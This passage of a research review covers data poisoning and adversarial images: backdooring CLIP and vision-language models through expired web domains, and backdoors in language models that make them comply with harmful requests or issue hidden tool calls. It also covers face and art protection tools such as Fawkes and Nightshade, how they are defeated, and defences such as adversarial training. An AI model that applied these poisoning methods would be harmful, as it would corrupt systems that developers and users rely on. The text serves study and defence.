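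Checking hashes stops an attacker from swapping images, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise altered the others. A user who checks the hashes therefore keeps only a third of the dataset. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could make an adversarial example that passes the check. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

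### A few pairs among three million

An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. To see why this can be enough, it helps to know how a model such as CLIP learns from captioned images. It has one encoder for images and another for text. For an image x_j in a batch with captions c_1 to c_N, training reduces

−log( exp(s(x_j, c_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(x_j, c_k)/τ) )

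where s is the cosine similarity between the features of the image and those of the caption, and τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. Training applies the same formula with images and captions exchanged. The loss falls when an image's features move towards those of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture, the user compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

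In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tried to make a model classify an unrelated target image as a basketball. They added the image to the training set several times, each time with a different caption that mentioned basketballs. The captions have to differ because training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving either the image's features or the caption's, and only moving the image's features helps the attacker. With several captions, moving the features of the one image is easier than moving those of all the captions.

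One experiment measured the attack's success rate by training 32 models on CC3M, with a random target image and a random ImageNet class for each attack. Three poisoned image-caption pairs among three million gave the target image the chosen label 40% of the time. Each model went through the training set 30 times, so it trained on a poisoned pair 90 times in total. On a set of 15 million captioned photographs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time.

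Clean-label attacks on classifiers need many more images than attacks on models trained on image-text pairs from the web, because they can't use mislabelled copies of the target image. Nobody checks the millions of web pairs for such copies.

For the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a small checkered patch, covering less than 1% of the image, on 300 different photographs and gave each a caption for the chosen class. The trained model then gave the chosen label to about half of the new images with the patch, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with the 2.3 million image-caption pairs from CC3M that they could still download. With the same share of poisoned pairs, 0.01%, the patch worked every time on a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.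 With ten times that share, it worked 99.8% of the time on a vision transformer.

A false caption doesn't stand out in uncurated data, because captions from the web are often vague or wrong and developers accept this noise in exchange for more data. Web captions also mention far more things than a fixed list of classes does, so an attacker can look for existing captions that contain the right word and replace only the images.

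Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing ones that had suitable captions and were on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy gave the target image the label they had chosen 60% of the time. In a second test, the same number of poisoned images made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a particular image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

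An attacker could also keep the captions accurate. Huang and colleagues put the patch only on images whose captions already contained the target word, "banana". When they poisoned 0.07% of the image-caption pairs, about 1,600 images, the backdoor worked 95% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 19% of the time on the vision transformer.

### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

If a backdoor needs 0.01% of the training set, an attacker must poison 300 images in a dataset of three million, but 40,000 in a dataset of 400 million. If it needs a fixed number of images, 300 might be enough for either dataset, and the larger one would be easier to poison because its images come from more places.

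The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned share of the text was 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

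The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The required number depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make a language-model agent issue hidden tool calls. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

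The closest experiment on images, by Carlini and Terzis, partly agrees. They kept 300 poisoned images and increased the training set from 50,000 to three million, so the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. The backdoor stayed about as strong. With 75 poisoned images, it also kept its strength in training sets of up to a million images, but weakened at two and three million. They measured strength by how similar the patch made the features of different images, which varies less between training runs than the success rate does. So clean data can dilute a small number of poisons. Three million images is less than a hundredth of LAION-400M, and we can't tell from this experiment whether 300 poisons would still be enough there.

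Larger models were easier to backdoor. The backdoor never worked in models with one million parameters, worked in some with five million, and worked consistently in those with 30 million.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports tests of a backdoor meant to push an image into any class the attacker likes, with 12,000 poisoned images each time. It succeeded 99.7% of the time on a version of ImageNet with 2,000 classes, 91.8% with 4,000 and 47.3% with 6,000. A simpler backdoor fell from almost 100% to almost zero between 2,000 and 4,000 classes. The number of classes grew along with the number of images, so the attack had to teach the model more associations with the same number of poisons. Divided evenly, the poisons come to six per class in the smallest test and two in the largest. So although the fall in success seems to contradict the idea that a fixed number of poisons is enough for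 a training set of any size, it doesn't prove that clean images diluted them.

The number of poisoned images plausibly matters more for a simple backdoor, because clean images don't contain the trigger and training on them does little to make the model unlearn it. A clean-label attack on one target image is different, because the training set may contain many similar images with the correct label, and training on those images would counteract the attack. This would fit the results of Schwarzschild and colleagues, who kept the poisoned share at 1% and found that larger datasets strengthened some attacks and weakened others.

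For a backdoor with one trigger and one wrong answer, the number of poisoned images therefore predicts success better than their share of the training set does, at least for sets of up to a few million images. For other attacks on images, neither figure is enough to predict success.

### Backdoors in vision-language models

In most studies of backdoors in vision-language models, the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, usually a fairly small set of images paired with captions or with questions and answers. In some studies, the attacker only supplies data, which someone could do by publishing a poisoned dataset. In others, the attacker trains the model and then distributes it, as in BadNets.

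Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, studied an attacker who only supplies data and doesn't know the victim's architecture or training procedure. The trigger is a faint pattern computed to disturb CLIP's features. To make a poison, the attacker uses an image generator to redraw the main part of a photograph, so that the image's CLIP features move towards those of a picture with the trigger. The result looks natural and keeps the photograph's correct caption. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model describe people as dogs.

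With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, Guo and colleagues' attack succeeded 84% to 88% of the time on image captioning, on four open models including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL. Five older clean-label attacks, designed for classifiers or video, succeeded 7% to 15% of the time. The researchers suggest that the older attacks fail because a caption requires much richer information than a class label. With 2% of the data poisoned, their own attack succeeded about 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

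The attacker in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also supplies only data, but with false captions. Each poisoned photograph has a small second picture in one corner and a caption that describes only the small picture. The model learns to describe whatever is in the corner. The attacker can therefore choose a new false description after training, whereas two earlier backdoors never worked for a description the attacker hadn't chosen in advance.

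A visible picture in the corner would give the attack away, so Lin and colleagues replaced it with faint noise that has a similar effect on the features of a public image encoder. This step resembles the transfer attacks on closed models. On three open models, the noise produced the chosen description 78% to 86% of the time at ε = 16/255 and 57% to 69% of the time at 8/255. An unpoisoned model gave that description less than 2% of the time at either bound, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the effect. The visible picture is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because even the unpoisoned model described it 43% of the time.

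Attacks often fail when the poisoned share of the training set is small. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks that alter only the data, found that several image triggers worked poorly on LLaVA-1.5 when 1% of the examples carried them, but all of these triggers worked consistently at about 5%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) used three attacks that also need only altered data, and none worked on a LLaVA model when 0.1% of the examples were poisoned.

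Attackers who control the training have more options. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker trains the backdoored model on only 3,000 image-text pairs, without access to the data that a user may later train it on. In *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026), the attacker is a company or developer that fully controls a model and offers it to others. The attacker trains the model to answer a hidden question of the attacker's choice whenever the image contains a certain noise pattern. A driving system that asks for the closest object might then get the second closest, which is hard to recognise as an attack because it fits the scene. Neither study shows what an outsider could do by posting images on the web.

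*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests a defence against both kinds of attack. Some of the attacks only alter images and answers, while others add terms to the training loss, which requires control of the training. Each attack uses 3,000 examples, of which 10% are poisoned by default and more where 10% wasn't enough.

Ten percent of a 3,000-example dataset is only 300 examples, which may be within reach of someone who buys a few domains. Carlini and Terzis used the same number among three million. The large percentages in these studies may therefore partly reflect small datasets, and a backdoor that fails at 0.1% may have had too few poisoned examples. To test this, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and add clean data, as Souly and colleagues did for text.

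### What stands in the attacker's way

Dataset maintainers may filter the images and remove duplicates before publishing the list, but an attacker can swap the images afterwards, so whoever downloads the dataset has to clean it again. Carlini and Terzis also point out that ordinary deduplication isn't a security measure. A little random noise is enough to make copies of one target image differ, and backdoor poisons are different photographs anyway.

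Filters that look for unusual features are a more serious obstacle. Huang and colleagues trained a model on the poisoned data, then measured how far each image's features were from those of its nearest neighbours in a random batch. Using fewer poisoned images makes the attack easier to carry out, but it also makes them easier to find, because they resemble one another and little else. At a share of 0.01%, only about one in ten batches of 1,024 images contains a poison, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are nearly always clean images with very different features.

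With a ResNet-50 encoder, the filter ranked a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 96% of the time for every trigger tested. Discarding the most suspicious 10% of the pairs and retraining reduced most backdoors' success rates to below 1%, with little effect on accuracy. The filter was weaker with a vision transformer, ranking clean-label poisons correctly only about 70% of the time. The researchers tested the filter on existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about it might design poisons with less unusual features.

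They also found what may be an accidental backdoor. CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. The researchers used a trained model to compute a pattern that makes the model identify other images as this cake. The pattern worked 92% of the time on their own model, and a similar one worked 99% of the time on a public model trained on a related dataset, CC12M. The repeated images show how much ordinary cleaning can miss. But the patterns are weaker evidence of a backdoor, since an optimised pattern can sometimes push many images into one class even in an unpoisoned model.

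Poisons also have to survive any later training. Carlini and Terzis trained a new last layer on top of their poisoned image encoders, using 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures. The attack on a single target image still worked whenever it had worked before, but some of the backdoors no longer did. In language models, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They didn't test whether one planted early would survive the full training of a commercial assistant. A developer who builds a vision-language model on CLIP's encoder adds several stages of training that a backdoor planted in CLIP's training data would have to survive.

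Documented attacks on deployed vision models are scarce. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M they found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

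That search suggests that no large, crude attacks happened through expired domains up to 2022. It could have missed a small one, since a few hundred poisoned images would be easy to overlook among 183 million changed images.

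## Can people alter their own images to stop models learning from them?

People can alter their images so that a model trained on them does badly on unaltered ones, but the protection tends not to last. In 2020, photographs altered with a tool called Fawkes kept three commercial face recognition services from recognising a person. A face recognition model published less than a year later resisted Fawkes's changes. Altering only some of the images in a large training set does little harm to the model as a whole.

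In this kind of poisoning, the attacker owns the images and the victim trains a model on them without permission.

### Adversarial examples as training images

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, had in mind a social media company that slightly alters all its users' pictures before publishing them, so that outsiders who copy the pictures can't train a good model on them. The aim is general damage, and an exact solution would again require predicting the outcome of training. Fowl and colleagues avoided this by training a network on the unaltered images, fixing its weights w*, and looking for the changes δ_i that maximise

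Σ_i L(w*, x_i + δ_i, y_i)

The results are ordinary adversarial examples, made with 250 steps of projected gradient descent. Each keeps its correct label, so a dog that the network now classifies as a cat is still labelled "dog". In a second version, the attack moves all images of a class towards the same wrong class, for example all dogs towards "cat".

Researchers used a ResNet-18 to alter the whole CIFAR-10 training set, with ε = 8/255, and trained new models of five architectures on it. These models classified 6% to 11% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10% and training on the unaltered set gave 92% to 95%. Random noise of the same size lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy only to 90.5%. The choice of network used to alter the images mattered little, since training sets made with four other architectures also left every model below 24%.

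On ImageNet, the untargeted version reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, and the version with fixed wrong classes reduced it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted changes push many images towards the same few classes, so the changes are less useful for telling the labels apart and the model tends to ignore them.

Models trained on the altered images classified over 99.9% of them correctly, but a ResNet-18 recognised only 6% of the same pictures without the changes. It had learned to connect the label "dog" with the faint cat features in the altered dog pictures, so it classified real cats as dogs.

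Giving each image the wrong label that the original network assigned it after the attack made the images useful again, much as in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. A new ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled images reached 79.0% accuracy on ordinary images, instead of 6.25%. Someone who copies the altered images can't easily relabel them this way, because they don't have the network that produced the changes.

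In one variation, the researchers removed all the cat pictures from the relabelled set. The new model could still recognise cats, which it had learned from pictures of another class altered towards "cat". It could not recognise frogs, because the only images labelled "frog" had been the altered cats. The set still contained plenty of frog pictures, but the attack had altered them towards "truck", so they were labelled "truck".

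### When only some of the images are altered

Most people control a tiny part of any training set, so Fowl and colleagues trained models on a mix of altered and unaltered images and compared them with models trained on the unaltered images alone. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Unaltered share | CIFAR-10, unaltered images only | CIFAR-10, altered images added | ImageNet, unaltered images only | ImageNet, altered images added |
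|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.3 | 85.3 | 45.2 | 47.8 |
| 20% | 87.9 | 88.2 | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| 50% | 92.5 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| 80% | 93.9 | 93.7 | 64.7 | 64.0 |

The altered images were almost useless for training, but they did little damage to what the model learned from the unaltered ones. Even when 90% of the images were altered, the CIFAR-10 model was 85% accurate.

Altering images works better for someone who wants to protect only one class of images, such as photographs of their own face. In a test on WebFace, a collection of face photographs, researchers altered all the training pictures of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others alone. The trained model recognised the 50 people in 8% of new, unaltered photographs, compared with 86% without protection.

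### Making the loss too easy to reduce

An adversarial example raises the loss of the network it is made on. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did the opposite and looked for changes that lower it. Their method alternates between two tasks with the same goal:

choose the weights w and the changes δ to minimise Σ_i L(w, x_i + δ_i, y_i)

The method trains a surrogate model for a few steps, then shifts each image's pixels in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss, keeping every change within ε. It repeats both steps until the surrogate makes very few errors on the altered images.

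The pattern added to an image is meant to make the model confident in the correct class, because a model learns little from an image it already gets right. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives to that class. If the pattern raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient changes from −0.5 to −0.01, and the image has a fiftieth of the influence on that score.

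With ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on altered CIFAR-10 images classified 19.9% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94.8% when trained on the original data. Altering the training images for 100 ImageNet classes reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 12.2%. Using one shared pattern for all the images in a class lowered accuracy further, to 16.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.7% on the ImageNet classes.

Altering only some of the images had the same limits as in the table above. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the images altered reached about 87% accuracy, slightly more than the 84% from training on the unaltered 20% alone. When Huang and colleagues altered only the bird images, the model failed on birds but learned the other classes normally. In the WebFace test with 50 protected people, recognition fell to 16%. Fowl and colleagues later achieved half that rate.

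The same model could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person. This task, face verification, compares the features of two pictures and doesn't need the person's name. The model had learned good face features from the 10,525 unprotected people. A person can therefore make a model unreliable at naming them, but can't stop it from learning about faces in general.

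Huang and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial examples and found that a network could learn from them. Their disagreement with Fowl and colleagues probably comes partly from how thoroughly each team optimised its images. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, models trained on the images reached 16.5% accuracy when the attack took 50 steps and 6.25% when it took 250. Fowl and colleagues also shifted and cropped the images while making the changes.

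Later work suggests that many of these methods succeed by giving the model a shortcut, a simple pattern that lets it predict the label without recognising the object. *Availability attacks create shortcuts* reports that the changes to the images are almost linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier can identify an image's class from the changes alone. In the paper's experiments, separable patterns generated without optimisation worked as well as the optimised ones and took seconds rather than dozens of hours to produce for ImageNet.

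However, a shortcut doesn't have to be linear. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested autoregressive perturbations. A linear classifier could sort these perturbations correctly only 39.6% of the time, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images had just 13.8% accuracy.

### Removing the shortcut

A pattern that the model finds easy to learn can also be easy to remove. Adversarial training works against most of these methods because it requires the model to give the right answer even after small changes to the pixels, and a faint added pattern is then no longer a reliable clue. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared it with a cheaper method of their own, orthogonal projection. They train a linear classifier on the altered images for 20 passes. Its weights come to resemble the added patterns, and the method then removes these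 directions from every image:

x ← x − Q Qᵀ x

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the classifier's weights. Suppose an image has two pixels with values (2, 1), and Q has one column, the pattern (0.6, 0.8). The image contains 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units of this pattern. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the image leaves (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of the pattern.

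The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18 trained in three ways.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.4 | 87.2 | 90.2 |
| Adversarial examples (Fowl and colleagues) | 8.0 | 85.3 | 14.7 |
| Unlearnable, separate change per image | 24.6 | 85.6 | 65.2 |
| Unlearnable, one pattern per class | 14.5 | 85.6 | 90.0 |
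| Robust unlearnable | 26.9 | 87.1 | 25.8 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 15.4 | 11.8 | 87.9 |
| One-Pixel Shortcut plus unlearnable pattern | 20.1 | 12.2 | 39.4 |

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced the robust version, which redesigned the changes to keep the loss low during adversarial training as well. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues overcame it by adjusting the training settings. One-Pixel Shortcut changes the same pixel in every image of a class by any amount, so training against small changes doesn't help. However, a linear classifier finds the pixel immediately. Combining One-Pixel Shortcut with an unlearnable pattern gave the best protection in the table, but left a visibly wrong pixel.

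Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on large datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 47.9% because of it. Ordinary image processing takes much less computation, and *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) reports that simple compression, including JPEG and conversion to greyscale, defeats 12 protection methods. But smoothing Fowl and colleagues' images raised accuracy only to 11.9%, so the type of processing matters.

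Low accuracy also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about the protected images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on altered images, replaced the last layer, and trained only that layer on 5,000 unaltered pictures. With the adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues, accuracy rose to 70.0%, compared with 36.0% for a network with random weights. For unlearnable examples, the gain over random weights was under four percentage points. What the networks retain is a weakness for anyone who wants to keep their pictures' content out of a model, but it is of little practical use to the model trainer, who could reach about 82% by training a whole network on the same 5,000 pictures.

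### Fawkes

*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) applies feature collision to a person's entire photo collection. It is designed for people who post photographs that a company might copy to train a face recognition model. The program searches a public collection for a person whose features differ greatly from the user's, then alters each of the user's photographs until its features nearly match those of a picture of that other person. It limits the change using a measure of visible difference between the original and altered photographs instead of the usual ε.

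Suppose a face recognition system compares two features and names the person in the nearest stored photograph. A user alters all her posted photographs, which moves them from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Another person's photographs are at (2, 1). A street camera's new picture of her is unaltered, so it lies at (4, 0), about 5.7 from her posted photographs and 2.2 from the other person's, and the system gives the wrong name. If the system also has one unaltered photograph of her at (3.8, 0.1), that photograph is nearest, and the system identifies her.

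When the user and the company had the same feature extractor, the altered photographs prevented recognition in every test. Changes made on one extractor often had little effect on another, so Shan and colleagues gave the user's extractor some adversarial training. After that, protection was at least 95% across four different extractors, and 100% against models trained from scratch. By contrast, Fowl and colleagues' poisons depend on fragile features and hardly worked when made on a robust network.

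The researchers gave 50 altered photographs of one team member to commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then submitted 32 unaltered photographs of the same person for recognition. Alterations computed with an ordinary extractor prevented recognition 100% of the time at Microsoft, 34% at Amazon and 0% at Face++. Alterations computed with the adversarially trained extractor prevented it every time at all three. The researchers had no access to the services' models, but they tested only one person's photographs.

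Fawkes works well only if nearly all of a user's identifiable photographs are altered. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's training photographs were unaltered. The researchers suggest opening a second account under another name and filling it with someone else's photographs, altered to have the features of the user's real face. In their experiments, this kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photographs were unaltered, assuming the user knew the company's feature extractor.

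Blurring, noise and JPEG compression did not defeat Fawkes without also making the system worse at recognising everyone else. A very robust model reduced protection to 64%, though more visible changes to the images brought it back to 100%. Shan and colleagues said a later method might overcome their tool and expose photographs people had already posted.

### The model trainer moves last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that altering photographs has a permanent weakness, because the owner can't change a copy that a company has already taken. The company can keep it for years, study the tool that altered it, and then choose a training method. Someone who wears specially printed glasses to fool a camera is in a better position, because they can change the glasses when the model changes.

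"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested the first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020 and downloaded 500,000 times, an update from April 2021, and a similar tool called LowKey on photographs of 530 celebrities. Each of the 20 trials altered all the training pictures of a different celebrity. Against an older face recognition model, the alterations raised the error rate for the protected person from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

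A company that knows about the tools can defeat them without seeing their code. The researchers ran each tool on public photographs of other people and trained the model to give each person's altered and unaltered pictures the same name. The model's error rate for protected people was then no higher than for anyone else. They also trained a detector on pictures of 25 people. On pictures of 20 others, it found 99.8% of the altered images, and 99.8% of the images it flagged were altered. The company could discard the altered pictures and keep any unaltered ones, or a government could use the detector to look for people who try to hide.

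A company that has never heard of these tools can still defeat them by waiting for newer models. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised errors only on the model it was built against. The updated version fooled several other models but failed against MagFace, which was published in March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. These failures conflict with the perfect scores that Shan and colleagues reported, although the two teams tested different models and the earlier commercial test covered one person.

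Updating the tool didn't protect people whose older pictures had been altered with the first version. When half of a person's pictures had the first version's changes and half had the update's, the model that the update was designed to fool was wrong only 6% of the time, because the old pictures were enough to identify the person.

The researchers found the same decline in ordinary transfer attacks. Adversarial examples they made on four ImageNet networks available in 2015 fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones. Better attack methods can transfer to newer networks, as the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues found, but a picture posted in 2015 keeps the changes made to it then.

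A company can avoid losing accuracy by using its best model by default and switching to a more robust one when the match is weak. In the tests, such a pair was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on ordinary photographs and still resisted the altered ones. Many people also have old, unaltered photographs online, and a company could use only pictures from before the first tools appeared. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against such uses of face recognition rather than better tools. They add that the tools can do harm if they persuade cautious people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

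The tests favoured the company by using curated collections of photographs and having only one person at a time use a tool. Other choices favoured the user. Every one of the user's training pictures had been altered, and a single unaltered picture greatly reduced the protection. All the pictures were also aligned and of a fixed size beforehand, so the changes didn't have to survive unknown processing by the company.

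### Artists and image generators

Image generators raise a similar problem for artists, because someone can fine-tune one on a small collection of an artist's work to produce new pictures in the same style. The University of Chicago group behind Fawkes released Glaze in 2023 to prevent this. Glaze uses a generator to redraw the artist's picture in a very different style. It then alters the original slightly until its features match those of the redrawn version, so that a generator trained on the altered picture learns the wrong style. In the group's tests, which included ratings by artists, Glaze disrupted style copying more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time when the copyist tried countermeasures. An artist has to treat most of the pictures a copyist might collect, since a few untreated ones can be enough for fine-tuning.

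The same group's Nightshade is meant to damage the generator itself. For instance, it alters a picture of a dog until its features resemble a cat's, while the caption still mentions a dog. A generator trained on enough of these pairs draws cats when a user asks for dogs. Fewer than 100 such images could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a public generator, responded to one prompt, and the damage spread to related words. A small number can be enough because any one subject appears in only a small share of the training pictures.

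Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. One of the most effective ways they found to defeat the protection was to add random noise to a picture and then enlarge it with a publicly available program that redraws the fine detail. Generators fine-tuned on the cleaned pictures copied the artists' styles so well that people often couldn't tell the results from copies based on unprotected work. The makers of Glaze responded with an update, which can't help pictures that someone has already downloaded, and argued that imperfect protection still makes copying harder.

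LightShed, presented in 2025, is a network trained on protected and unprotected pictures. It estimates the pattern that a tool has added, so it can detect protected pictures and subtract the pattern. It recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both Chicago tools, replied that they remain useful as a deterrent, because every obstacle gives companies more reason to reach agreements with artists. Deterrence is a weaker aim than keeping a style out of every future model, but it doesn't require permanent protection.

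Newer protections face the same kinds of cleaning. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) studied changes designed to stop a generator from learning a new object from a few pictures. Strong JPEG compression made these changes more like random errors. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports a protection that withstands DiffPure, a method that adds noise to a picture and uses an image generator to reconstruct it. This is progress, but a protected picture also has to withstand cleaning methods developed later.

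### Use and research in 2026

Researchers were still trying to make such protections more durable in 2026. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective changes to images, cites new work on unlearnable examples that survive data augmentation. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) addresses the weakness of unlearnable examples when the model being trained starts from pretrained weights. With its method, BAIT, accuracy was slightly lower than with training on clean data when 10% to 30% of the images were protected. At higher shares, accuracy still rose a little, though less than with older methods.

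Outside research, some people want to use poisoning as protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes artists who use tools like Nightshade and activists who post false information in the hope that future models will learn from it. It notes that AI companies filter their data, and that the damage could instead fall on specialised systems in hospitals or banks, which often learn from smaller datasets with fewer checks. The article gives no figures for how many people use the tools and no example of a commercial model the tools have damaged.

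## What protects a model from transferred and poisoned images?

No known defence stops either attack without a serious drawback or a strong assumption about the attacker. Training on adversarial examples made from public models kept one ImageNet classifier 63% accurate under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by only two percentage points. But an attacker who has the classifier's weights can fool it every time. Against poisoning, a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data gives a mathematical guarantee, but for half of CIFAR-10's test images the guarantee covers no more than nine inserted or removed training images.

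### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. Before each update, the training program alters the images in the batch to raise the current model's loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the general form of this problem:

choose the weights w to minimise Σ_i max L(w, x_i + δ_i, y_i)

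where the maximum is over all changes δ_i within the perturbation bound ε. The method assumes nothing about what the attacker knows, but it does assume that the attacker stays within the ε used in training.

Using N steps of projected gradient descent to find the worst change to each image makes training about N times slower. A single step is much faster, but it can produce a model that only looks robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that such a model learns to weaken the one-step attack instead of resisting strong attacks. Its loss becomes slightly bumpy around each image, so the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful changes. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the changes on an undefended surrogate and transferring them to the defended model.

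Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on plain one-step attacks. It classified 85% of ordinary images correctly, but none under a white-box iterated attack with ε = 8/255. Starting each one-step training attack from a random point within the allowed region largely solved the problem. With a slightly longer step as well, accuracy under the same iterated attack was 46%, about as good as with the slower method of training on iterated attacks, and training took 12 minutes.

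On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained with ε = 2/255 classified 60.9% of ordinary images correctly and 43.4% under white-box attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of unaltered images correctly, so the protection lowered accuracy by around 15 percentage points. They list several other defences that had looked strong until someone designed a better attack, whereas adversarial training with projected gradient descent had held up.

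### Training against other people's models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed training a model on adversarial examples made on other models. In the version described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the defender trains three reference classifiers, makes one-step adversarial examples on each, and adds them to the training data of a fourth. The fourth model can't weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradient, because they don't depend on its weights. This defence is suited to attacks that rely on transfer from a surrogate resembling the reference models. The most robust model that Tramèr's group trained this way won the first round of the NIPS 2017 defence contest.

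A classifier can also refuse to answer. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added a "NULL" label for invalid inputs and trained the model to assign it a higher probability the more an image had been altered. They report that the model resisted transferred images and kept its accuracy on ordinary ones. The defender must still decide what to do with a rejected image, which could be a problem for a car that has to read a road sign.

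Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed PubDef to defend against attackers who use models that anyone can download. They assume that the attacker can use any public model for the same task and any known attack method, but can't train a model or send many queries to the victim model. They argue that secrecy and monitoring should deal with other attackers, so the model itself only has to withstand this easy and common attack.

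For each training image x, the defender makes an adversarial example x′_j on each of several public surrogates and minimises

L(w, x, y) + Σ_j π_j · L(w, x′_j, y)

where the weights π_j determine how much each surrogate counts and add up to one. Choosing one surrogate at random at each step worked about as well as more complicated rules. Because the altered images don't depend on w, the defender can make them all in advance. With 50 passes through the training set, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that this takes about half as long as adversarial training.

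One defense is to train four models, each against a different surrogate, and pick one at random for each image. If attacker and defender both choose their odds optimally, this defense gets 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single model trained against all four surrogates had at least 90% accuracy against each of them, so a model can resist one surrogate without giving up resistance to another.

The choice of surrogates matters more than their number. For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues trained against four surrogates: one ordinary model, two adversarially trained with different limits on how much an image could be changed, and one trained to handle noise and blur. Training against all 24 public models in the study instead raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about as much.

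The final tests paired each of the 24 public models with each of 11 attack methods, for 264 combinations. The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary images and under whichever combination lowered accuracy the most.

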